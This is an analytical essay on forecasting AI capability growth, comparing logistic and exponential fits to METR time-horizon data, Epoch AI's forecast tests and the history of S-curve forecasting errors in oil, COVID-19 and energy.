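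### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the errors are systematic, so they would not cancel out over many forecasts. Fits made too early tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling close to twice the current level. These are the same mistake, because a logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived.

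Twice the current level is also a natural guess for someone who knows nothing about the ceiling. If the ceiling could be of any order of magnitude, a standard assumption gives it a 1/x chance of exceeding x times the current level, so its median is twice that level. An early fit can therefore look like a measurement while giving little more than this guess.

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who began fitting logistic curves in the 1980s, reached a similar conclusion from experience. His paper *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) warns that a fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisy data make this worse. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, finds that standard methods underestimate the ceiling and that the bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve.

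Noise may also bias published ceilings downward. If the last few points are low by chance, the data appear to bend downward and the fit returns a definite, low ceiling. If they are high by chance, no logistic curve can follow the upward bend, so the fit returns an enormous ceiling that an analyst is likely to dismiss rather than publish.

Forecasts of "peak oil" show these errors. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. His approach treats total oil extracted as an S-curve, so annual production follows a bell shape and peaks at the inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues compiled the predictions that followed. Forecasters repeatedly announced that a world peak was imminent, but production kept rising. Not all of them fitted an S-curve directly, but they misjudged the timing under conditions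 that were unusually good for the method, with plentiful data and a finite amount of oil in the ground.

Early forecasts of COVID-19 erred in the same direction. In *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020) forecast a final total of about 1.76 million US cases, 99% of them by mid-July 2020. They acknowledged that early predictions are often misleading, and Sandberg and colleagues list their forecast among those that proved too optimistic. Another forecast from July 2020 put total infections worldwide at 14.12 million, less than a tenth of the number recorded by the following year. Later waves, which a single S-curve cannot represent, explain part of the failure.

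Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, depending on how damping is likely to set in. If damping starts suddenly, as in their piecewise example, a logistic fitted just beforehand will put the ceiling far too high because the data contain no sign of a slowdown. The bias towards low ceilings is a good reason to distrust a forecast of an imminent plateau, but it does not show that the real ceiling is far away.

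### How much of the curve is enough

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Modis and Alain Debecker measured how reliable logistic forecasts can be under good conditions. They generated artificial data along known S-curves, varying the size of the random errors and how much of the curve the data covered, then fitted about 35,000 curves to see how well the fits recovered the originals. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

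In his 2007 article, Modis gives the confidence level for the same result as 95%. The lower figure of 90% is almost certainly right, because it appears in the study's abstract and Modis (1992), in *Prediction*, describes the result as holding "nine times out of ten". Using 90% instead of 95% doubles the expected rate of misses from one in twenty to one in ten.

Few forecasters of S-curves report any uncertainty, and *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, calls the Debecker–Modis study unique in measuring it. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, applies its tables to three real cases:

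| Series | Share of the curve covered | Uncertainty of the ceiling | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | 95% |
| World energy consumption | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| US oil from older methods | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |

These margins assume that the process is logistic and will stay so. Using them also requires an estimate of the ceiling, to work out how much of the curve the data cover. If that estimate is too low, the data will seem to cover more of the curve than they do, and the margin of error will look too small. For example, a series that has reached 100 units appears half complete if the fitted ceiling is 200. If the true ceiling is 1,000, the series is only a tenth complete, and the 20% margin for a half-complete curve does not apply.

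Measurements of AI time horizons also have errors much larger than 10% per point, as METR's wide interval for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Estimating the ceiling on AI progress to within 20% would require both better measurements and independent evidence that progress had passed the halfway point.

Modis counters the low bias by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, "within reason", which leaves a lot to judgment. Even with this correction, his forecast for the number of US Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replies that this was within the expected error, which is fair, although the miss was in the direction he had tried to correct for.

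Wagenvoort's correction is more systematic. Estimates of the growth rate and the noise are roughly unbiased, so he uses them to simulate many histories, measures how far the usual fit falls short on those, and adjusts the real estimate by that amount. In a separate analysis of 120 past technologies, he found that adoption curves are typically asymmetric, and he built this pattern into a forecasting method. Even with so many past cases as a guide, the method's 90% range for solar power in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 36.

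S-curve fits have also done worse than simpler methods. *Rethinking s curves for policy driven energy technologies* (2026) forecast wind and solar power using only the data available at earlier dates, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Measures of how fast a technology grows in each phase of its expansion outperformed fitted S-curve parameters.

### Does AI capability meet the conditions?

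In the 2007 article, Modis recommends fitting a logistic only to a well-defined "species" that can multiply, in a niche of finite capacity where its members compete for a limited resource. The species must also stay much the same as it grows. He considers the Soviet Union a better subject for an S-curve than the United States, because the Soviet mix of cultures changed little during the country's lifetime, while immigration kept changing the American one.

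AI capability meets these conditions poorly. A time horizon or an ECI score is a property of one model, not a count of things that multiply. Better models can attract money and speed up research, which loosely resembles reproduction, but the number of AI users or installed chips is a much closer match. The niche is also unclear, because nobody knows the longest task an AI system could ever complete. The "species" has changed too, since step-by-step reasoning changed how developers train models.

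Modis also accepts a good fit between the data and a large part of an S-curve as a reason to expect the rest of the curve. For AI, this argument would be circular, because the dispute is about whether the data cover a large part of the curve.

None of this implies that AI progress will continue forever. Any limit that gradually stops growth will produce some kind of S-curve, but there is no particular reason to expect that curve to be logistic.

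A logistic curve can fit years of data and still give a poor forecast. US oil production followed one closely until about 2008, when the curve was around 80% complete. Then hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, opened up shale oil, which supplied more than half of US output from the end of 2015. Modis regards logistic growth as a law of nature, and he argued in *Prediction* that forecasters should blame deviations on how they applied the model, not on the model itself. He treats fracking as a "mutation" with its own logistic curve, and his fit to oil from older methods remains excellent. That may be a sensible way to divide up oil production, but nobody could have used it to forecast total output before fracking took off.

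AI forecasts carry a similar risk. If a new training method lifts capability above a fitted ceiling, an analyst can always say that the old method did level off and the new one has its own curve. That might be true, but it would not help anyone who had relied on the forecast.

A logistic curve can fit the data for a century and still fail to predict what comes next. Cesare Marchetti's logistic model of the world's energy sources matched their market shares for more than a hundred years, but from the mid-1960s the shares of coal and natural gas began to drift away from it. Its supporters expected these deviations to disappear, but they grew. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, concludes more cautiously that S-curves are regularities in past data, with no causal force of their own. He considers technologies in their formative phase especially prone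 to overconfident fits.

Knowing the ceiling from other evidence would help far more than fitting the curve better. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than exist. In the simplest model, if each case initially infects three others, the disease starts to die out once two-thirds of the population have caught it. No comparable theory gives a maximum for AI capability, so forecasters have to study the limits on its inputs, such as money, chips and electricity.

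### Lindy's law as a fallback

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests a default for people who distrust such studies. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but objects to assuming it will do so right away. His examples include United Nations projections in which falling birth rates keep levelling off too soon, solar power forecasts that repeatedly expected growth to stall, and, first on his list, the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. He picked these cases because the slowdown came later than predicted, so they show that the error is common but not how often it happens.

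Alexander's default is Lindy's law, the rule that a process about which nothing else is known will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current trend in AI to 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within another two years.

The figure follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime. Let a be the trend's age and T its total duration, so that the fraction already elapsed, a/T, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within x more years if T is less than a + x, which means that the elapsed fraction must exceed a/(a + x). The chance of this is

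P(ends within x years) = 1 − a/(a + x)

For a = 7 and x = 2, this is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%. For x = 7 it is 50%, so the median is seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the formula's mean is infinite because very long durations remain too likely. The trend has a one-in-four chance of lasting more than 21 further years and a one-in-ten chance of lasting more than 63.

Whether seven more years is the mean or the median changes the forecast. The formula belongs to a family called Pareto distributions, in which the chance of lasting more than x further years is [a/(a + x)]^α. Alexander's 22% corresponds to α = 1. For the mean to be seven more years, α would have to be 2, which would lower the median to 2.9 years and raise the chance of an end within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Alexander says he does not know what assuming a Pareto distribution means in the case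 of AI.

The starting date matters just as much. Counting from the first reasoning models, about two years ago, gives a 50% chance that the trend ends within two years, while counting from the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 gives 12.5%. A defender of the rule can reply that the date should match the trend in question, and that none of these choices makes an imminent end nearly certain. That is enough for Alexander to put the burden of proof on people who are confident that the trend is about to break, but not enough to support 22% as a precise estimate.

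A trend can end by speeding up as well as by levelling off. Alexander's rule concerns when a trend changes shape, so the 22% covers both outcomes, and the rule gives no way to divide it between them. If METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is right, the old trend may already have ended by speeding up.

Critics can also object that the present is not a random moment in the trend's history, since people may ask when a trend will end because they have noticed signs of change. Sandberg and colleagues accept treating the present as a random moment when estimating the date of an inflection point, if the starting date is known, but they advise caution and refer to critiques by the physicist Carlton Caves. They reject this reasoning for the level of an S-curve, because the curve spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling and is unlikely to be halfway up at a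 random moment.

The most damaging objection to using Lindy's law here is that forecasters know something about AI. Alexander illustrates the law with two geysers. One last erupted 100,000 years ago and is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, while one that erupted ten minutes ago probably will. But a visitor who could measure the pressure underground would do better to use the measurement. Alexander agrees, and he offers the rule only to people who treat AI as a black box. He notes that forecasters who study data centres and spending think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. If they are right, a break within two years is less likely than the rule's estimate of 22%, but a further 21 years at the current rate is also much less likely than its estimate of one in four.

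## Curves fitted to the length of tasks AI can do

People fit growth curves to METR's time horizons more often than to any other data series. METR fits an exponential to the horizons of the leading models and summarises it as a doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI can do had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said the pace may have picked up in 2024. In January 2026 METR repeated the calculation with a larger set of tasks. The table gives both sets of results, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

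| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, new suite (228 tasks) | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time gets shorter from row to row, which could mean that progress keeps accelerating or that it sped up once, around the start of 2024. A single change would produce the same pattern because the rows overlap. Every model released since 2024 also counts in the two rows above, and a longer window mixes more of the slow years with the fast ones.

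The choice of tasks also affects the result. The doubling time since 2023 was a fifth shorter on the new suite than on the old one, for largely the same models. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It couldn't recalculate the full trend since 2019 in the same way, so the new-suite figure in the first row still uses the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

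The January figures also contained a mistake. The software that fitted each model's success curve penalised steep curves, so the fitted curves were all too shallow. This tended to understate the horizons of weak models and overstate those of strong ones. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table are therefore probably a little too short.

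The choice of tasks could explain some of the faster pace in 2024, when the leading models crossed much of the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises. But the pace stayed fast afterwards. On the new suite, the leading horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 113 days. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were 35% lower, the largest reduction METR found for any recent model when it tried other reasonable success curves, the doubling time would still be about 152 days, well below 196. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

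### METR's case against a logistic curve

Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line in minutes and a hyperbolic curve, and both fitted much worse than the exponential. They discussed S-curves only briefly, in an appendix. According to Ge and colleagues, the appendix reported that a fitted S-curve has its inflection point far in the future, but gave no figures to support this.

METR now gives two reasons on its website for not fitting a logistic. The first is that a logistic fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing. This can't be literally true, because a logistic with an enormous ceiling is practically identical to an exponential, so the best logistic always fits at least as well as the best exponential by the same measure of error. The second reason, which is sound, is that data from only the left side of the curve cannot determine the ceiling.

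### The logistic fit of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

Ge and colleagues tried it anyway. They fitted the curve

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

where h is a model's 50% time horizon in minutes, d is its release date and σ is the standard logistic function. The constant γ is the ceiling, called L in the growth equation, δ₁ is the growth constant k, and δ₂ sets the date of the inflection point. They used the old-suite horizons of 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

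The fitted logistic curve passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 5 minutes for the logistic and about 18 minutes for the exponential.

The logistic's much lower error is weak evidence that it forecasts better. Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the same 15 models they had used to fit the curves, and the logistic has three adjustable constants while the exponential has two. An extra constant nearly always reduces the error on the data used for fitting, whether or not it improves forecasts.

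Comparing the two curves by squared error in minutes also favours the logistic, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. Ge and colleagues' more elaborate model shows how much this matters. It treats base ability and reasoning as two separate S-curves and has more constants than the single logistic, but its error is 203.69, more than seven times as large. They had fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on tasks, not to minutes. They acknowledge that comparing models fitted in such different ways is not fair.

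Measuring error in squared minutes also lets the newest models dominate the total. A mean squared error of 339.93 over 15 models gives a total squared error of about 5,100, and a miss of 71 minutes on one model would account for all of it. A curve can be badly wrong about the early models while barely increasing the total, because their horizons were only seconds or minutes long.

The logistic matches the 2025 models so closely because it fits the earlier ones badly. Refitting it to METR's old-suite values, with the inflection point held at 6 June 2025, gives a horizon of about ten seconds for GPT-4 in March 2023, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of about 30, yet this adds less than 2 to the mean squared error. In the same refit, horizons double about every 80 days in the early years, far faster than they did in reality.

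### The ceiling and the missing model

The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but other figures give a rough estimate. On the old suite, the longest horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 (OpenAI's o3) and 109 minutes in July (xAI's Grok 4). The June inflection point, which is at half the ceiling, should be around 100 minutes, so the ceiling is about 200. The refit gives about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

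Ge and colleagues' preprint is dated 9 February 2026. By then METR had already measured a model above that level, Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to its public chart on 19 December 2025 with a horizon of 289 minutes on its old task suite. Ge and colleagues took their data from METR's public repository, which METR announced on 29 January 2026 that it had updated, but their list of 15 models leaves out Opus 4.5.

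Including the November 2025 scores would almost certainly have moved the inflection point. Between April and August 2025, the leading horizon rose by 44 minutes, from 94 to 138. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 173 minutes and Opus 4.5 scored 289, an average of 231, so the next three and a half months would have added 93 minutes. Growth in minutes would have been speeding up at the end of the series, and growth on a logistic curve speeds up only before the inflection point.

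The measurement for Opus 4.5 was very imprecise. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) stressed that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher who wrote the note had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and 3.5 hours is almost exactly the ceiling of the logistic fitted by Ge and colleagues. On its own, this measurement would have weakened the case for an inflection point in June 2025 without disproving it.

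The preprint later became *Position*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The preprint's title asked whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially and offered "a competing hypothesis", while the new title states that they are not. The abstract still reports an inflection point in the past and mentions no newer models.

### How the logistic did on later models

Later models are a fairer test of the curve than its error on the original 15. METR's change of task suite complicates the comparison, because the logistic's ceiling is in minutes measured on the old suite. One generous correction is to raise the ceiling by 55%, the largest increase from the old suite to the new one for any model measured on both. This raises it from 210 minutes to about 325.

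| Model | Horizon, old suite | Horizon, new suite | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 1.4 (old), 1.0 (new) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 719 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | | 431 minutes | 1.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | at least 960 minutes | at least 2.9 |

METR published the Opus 4.6 result on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander reproduced a chart on which the next model to appear lies far above the fitted curve.

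The plateau that the curve predicted did not happen. By November, recent models were completing tasks of about 40 hours on METR's newest suite, more than seven times the corrected ceiling. Leaving out the public tasks and also choosing the least favourable success curve could still bring Opus 4.6 below that ceiling. It is much harder to get Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, below the ceiling this way.

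Ge and colleagues also thought growth might have become linear in minutes. On the old suite, the leading horizon rose from 56 minutes in February 2025 to 173 in November, or about 13 minutes a month. At that rate, it would have taken another three and a half years to reach Opus 4.6's 719 minutes, and more than a year and a half to reach its 431 minutes on private tasks. METR reported both figures within about four months.

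METR's long-run exponential also failed on the new models, but in the other direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied the leading model would have a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Its author, who works at METR, published software engineering forecasts in January 2026 and found them much too conservative a month later.

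The next table shows when the length of tasks AI can do would have reached 16 and 40 hours at each of METR's three doubling times, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in late November 2025.

| Doubling time | 16 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | October 2026 | June 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| 89 days | April 2026 | August 2026 |

METR listed Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in early May. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that manage about 40 hours, came out in September. The 89-day trend was the closest of the three, but this is only a rough check, because the 40-hour result comes from a different suite and the starting point is uncertain. On the new suite, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Reaching 40 hours by early September would require doubling every 74 days from the bottom of that range, or every 165 days from the top.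 Both rates are faster than the trend since 2019.

Ge and colleagues said they aimed "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right about the fragility, since a forecaster who relied on the seven-month doubling time would have been badly wrong within a year. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods, but the 2026 models are strong evidence against it. They also wrote that new data should decide which curves forecast better, and on the new data their logistic did worse than the exponential they criticised. They do not appear to have published a reply to the criticism of their fit.

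### Four curves with the same fit

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avoids several problems of the Wharton comparison by fitting every candidate curve to the same task results with the same method and judging them all by the same measure.

The method is a Bayesian form of item response theory that estimates the AI models' abilities and the trend in ability over time together. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes people, plus a random amount, because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Ability depends on the model's release date through one of four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, or a saturating S-curve with a ceiling. Since ability behaves like the logarithm of task length, the straight line corresponds to exponential growth of the time horizon. The quadratic bends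 upwards, which corresponds to faster than exponential growth, and the power law can bend either way.

The author compared the curves by how well each would predict a result left out of the fit. On METR's new suite, with models up to GPT-5.2, the scores differed by about 6 points at most, which the author considered too small a difference to rank them, but the forecasts differed by years. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% success rate on tasks of one month and of 125 years. The author connects the second length with the AI Futures Project's idea of a fully automated programmer.

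| Shape of ability over time | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
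| Saturating S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Each interval covers uncertainty about one curve's constants, but not about whether the curve has the right shape. The choice of shape affects the forecast more than uncertainty about the constants does, because the same test results are compatible both with AI doing month-long tasks in late 2027 and with AI never doing them.

Early data can't determine an S-curve's ceiling, so the near-certainty in the last row that the curve will stay below one month probably comes from the author's assumptions. The author did not check how the results change under other assumptions. With a wider range of possible ceilings, the S-curve might well have reached one month in many of the simulated futures.

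The data did count against growth slower than exponential, because the power law could have bent downwards but the fit bent it upwards. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the author's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher objected in the comments that including models going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably rule out some of the shapes, and guessed that a straight line or a slight upward bend would fit best. When the author added the older models, the scores came even closer together, within about 3 points, but the data now had a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

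Another commenter, Korenblit, fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best breakpoint was in early 2024, after which ability rose more than seven times as fast as before. To compare this with a single line, he used stacking, a method that mixes the predictions of several curves in whatever proportions predict best. The broken line received 64% of the weight. He called this "a lean, not a clear win", since the broken and single lines fitted almost equally well. Measurements of the same models can support a single speed-up, a gradual one or none.

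The post also claims that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long. The author argues that METR's method describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, whereas a user faces a random one, and very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. METR's researcher replied that the method already comes close to averaging over random tasks, because it fits the success curve to the results from all tasks together. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the author had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The author withdrew the claim that METR's method measures typical tasks but stood by the shorter horizons, provided the recorded human times are correct.

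This dispute is mainly about how capable models are now and has less effect on the shape of the curve. Still, in the straight-line forecast for one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the choice of definition moves the date by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030, although the author says it moves the forecasts by no more than about a year.

### An S-curve in ability is a different hypothesis

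The LessWrong post and Ge and colleagues both use S-curves, but their predictions differ. In Ge and colleagues' logistic curve, the length of tasks in minutes levels off, while in the LessWrong curve, ability levels off, and ability is roughly the logarithm of that length.

Suppose time horizons start near 1 minute and finally level off at 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work. A logistic curve in minutes reaches its inflection point at 5,000 minutes, with one doubling left. An S-curve in ability reaches its inflection point halfway up the logarithmic scale, at 100 minutes, when the horizon has grown about a hundredfold and can still grow another hundredfold.

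If task length in minutes follows a logistic curve, its proportional growth rate falls from the start, so the speed-up since 2024 contradicts this model. If ability follows an S-curve instead, the proportional growth rate of task length rises until the inflection point and then falls, so the speed-up is compatible with being on the lower half of the curve.

The failure of a logistic curve fitted to task length in minutes is therefore little evidence about whether ability follows an S-curve. New models can only raise the lowest ceiling that the data allow. At one doubling every four months, a hundredfold increase takes more than two years, so new models could keep setting impressive records long after a real inflection point in ability.

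Lewis makes the related point that the steady rise of the ECI and the explosive growth of time horizons show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. Anyone who says AI progress is following an S-curve therefore has to say which quantity is levelling off.

### Epoch AI's forecasting test

A good fit to past data is weak evidence for a curve if it has enough adjustable constants. Epoch AI therefore judged its curves by how well they predicted results for AI models that were not in the data used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, recorded the errors in its forecasts for later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error on models released within the next six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

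It did this for four measures of capability from 2022 or 2023 to early 2026: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2. Counting only record-breaking models might make frequent releases look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. The main conclusions stayed the same.

On the first three measures, a single straight line since 2023 gave worse forecasts than curves that allowed a speed-up. The best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to models with and without reasoning training. Reasoning training began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and the models that had it showed both a one-off jump in performance and a steeper trend. Several smoothly accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the present growth rate precisely or say whether it was still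 rising.

Epoch AI had the benefit of hindsight when it chose to draw separate lines for reasoning models. Each round used only the earlier data, but Epoch AI already knew that these models had turned out to be important. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to separate them. It is also unclear whether reasoning itself caused the change. In the same few months, companies began to use more computing power to run each model and to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

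WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code in this test and can't use outside tools, a setting that companies have not focused on in their recent training. But the series covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be smaller in other kinds of work.

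The study can't show whether a plateau is coming, because none of its eight curves has a ceiling. Three are straight lines or combinations of straight lines, and the other five can only be straight or bend upwards. The study could still have detected one kind of slowdown, because one curve has a breakpoint after which it can become less steep. If progress had clearly dropped to a slower steady pace before 2026, that curve should have forecast better than the accelerating ones. The results are therefore evidence against a slowdown having already happened on the three measures, but not against an S-curve that bends later.

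Adding an S-curve as a ninth candidate would not have helped much. In the worked example with a 16-hour ceiling, the logistic was only 16% below the exponential after eight months. The horizons are uncertain by a factor of two, so a six-month forecast can hardly distinguish curves that close together. A test over several years could, but reasoning models have not existed for long enough.

One forecast expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) notes that the first estimate of faster growth since 2024 rested on only six data points. Its author accepted the faster pace but expected it to ease once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The reasoning is presumably that companies can multiply a small budget quickly, while a large one can grow only about as fast as their total spending. The doubling time on METR's newest suite is 3.6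 months, or about 110 days. That is somewhat longer than the 89 days in the January table but almost the same as the 109 days on the original suite. The differences between suites are large enough to explain the gap from the January figure, so the expected slowdown had not clearly begun by November 2026.

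## Successive S-curves and the arrival of new methods

A single S-curve describes one method approaching its limits. If a better method takes over in time, overall progress can continue long after each method has levelled off. Whether AI progress lasts therefore depends more on the supply of new methods than on the shape of the current curve.

### Adding and multiplying S-curves

Suppose a new method arrives every year and adds its own S-curve to the total. If all the methods have the same ceiling, the total grows by the same amount each year. It doubles when the second method matures, but the next doubling takes two more methods and the one after that takes four. For the total to grow exponentially, each method needs a higher ceiling than the last, for example 1 hour, then 10 hours, then 100 hours. If each ceiling is r times the previous one and a new method arrives every T years, the average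 proportional growth rate is ln(r)/T.

The gains from different methods can also multiply. If a new method arrives at intervals of T, and each eventually makes everything before it m times as effective, growth is exponential at an average rate of ln(m)/T, even if no method is larger than the last.

In both cases, the long-run rate depends on how much each new method adds and how often new methods arrive, not on the growth constant k of any one curve. A forecaster who knew the current method's S-curve exactly would therefore still not know the long-run trend.

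### Airspeed records

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, by Scott Alexander, uses the airspeed record as an example. As he understands it, the record rose through three or four generations of engine, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Engineers improved each type until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. A prediction of a lasting plateau based on the limits of propellers would have been wrong.

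The succession stopped with the last generation, which reached about 3,500 km/h, a record that still stands. The SR-71 set it in 1976 with turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. A faster method already existed, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967. Alexander blames a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. He thinks that, without fitting a curve to the records, a good engineer could have calculated the ramjet's limit and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a successor.

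Clayton Christensen argued in a 1992 study that progress may stall because people have forecast that a technology is maturing, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

### When the next curve should start

Modis wrote in his 2007 article that, for a smooth succession, a new process should be 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete. The combined speed of growth then follows a regular wave.

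Growth slows at times even in this ideal succession. If the two curves have the same ceiling and the same growth constant k, their inflection points are about 5.7/k apart under the rule. Halfway between them, the total grows at about 41% of its peak rate. A slowdown of that size between two methods would be normal and would not indicate a lasting plateau.

The rule is advice on when to introduce a replacement, and inventors do not have to follow it. Applying it also requires knowing the old process's ceiling, in order to tell when the process is 90% complete.

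Real technologies often progress less smoothly. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets. Their results contradicted the idea of a single S-curve, because performance looked more like a staircase, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps. Effective Executive's *The Myth of S-Curves* goes further and claims that most technologies have no S-shaped performance curve and that several have more than one, so growth can resume after a stall.

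This is a problem for both sides of the AI debate, since a technology can flatten without having reached its ceiling and can jump without its trend having become steeper. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out.

### The two-component model

Besides their single logistic, Ge and colleagues proposed a model in which two S-curves multiply. One represents the base model, including its size and training data. The other represents training in step-by-step reasoning. The time horizon of a model released on date d is

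h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b and r are logistic curves that rise from 0 to 1, and r is set to zero for models without reasoning. The constant γ₁ is the ceiling for those models, and full reasoning ability would multiply that ceiling by 1 + γ₂.

The fit puts the inflection point of base capability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. The second date was a forecast, because the newest model in the data came out in November 2025. Every reasoning model that Ge and colleagues used therefore came out before the estimated inflection point, and data from that part of a curve give little information about its ceiling.

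The two curves are also hard to tell apart. From December 2024 onwards, every model on the list is a reasoning model, except possibly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without reasoning. Their time horizons show only the combined effect of base capability and reasoning. Faster growth in the first and slower growth in the second could have produced nearly the same results.

The dates also fit poorly with Ge and colleagues' suggestion that base capability had plateaued by the time reasoning took over. On their fitted curve, base capability is only halfway to its ceiling in November 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, ten weeks before that, so the new method began far earlier than Modis's 90% rule would suggest. Two methods growing side by side could explain why progress sped up.

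Ge and colleagues tested the same structure with exponentials and with splines, a type of flexible curve, in place of the logistics. The mean squared errors were 203.69 for the logistics, 511.80 for the splines and 2,874.67 for the exponentials, and they concluded that logistic growth was more plausible within their model. But METR's single exponential has an error of only 339.93, and the version with exponentials can reproduce it almost exactly if γ₂ is very small. Fitting that version to minimise squared error in minutes would therefore have reduced its error to about 340. Its error was much higher because it was fitted to successes and failures on tasks instead.

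The forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off. In May, before the two curves separated, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is above both. An exponential that starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and doubles every 196 days reaches only about 6.4 hours on 3 July, or about 10 hours if raised by 55% to allow generously for METR's change of task suite.

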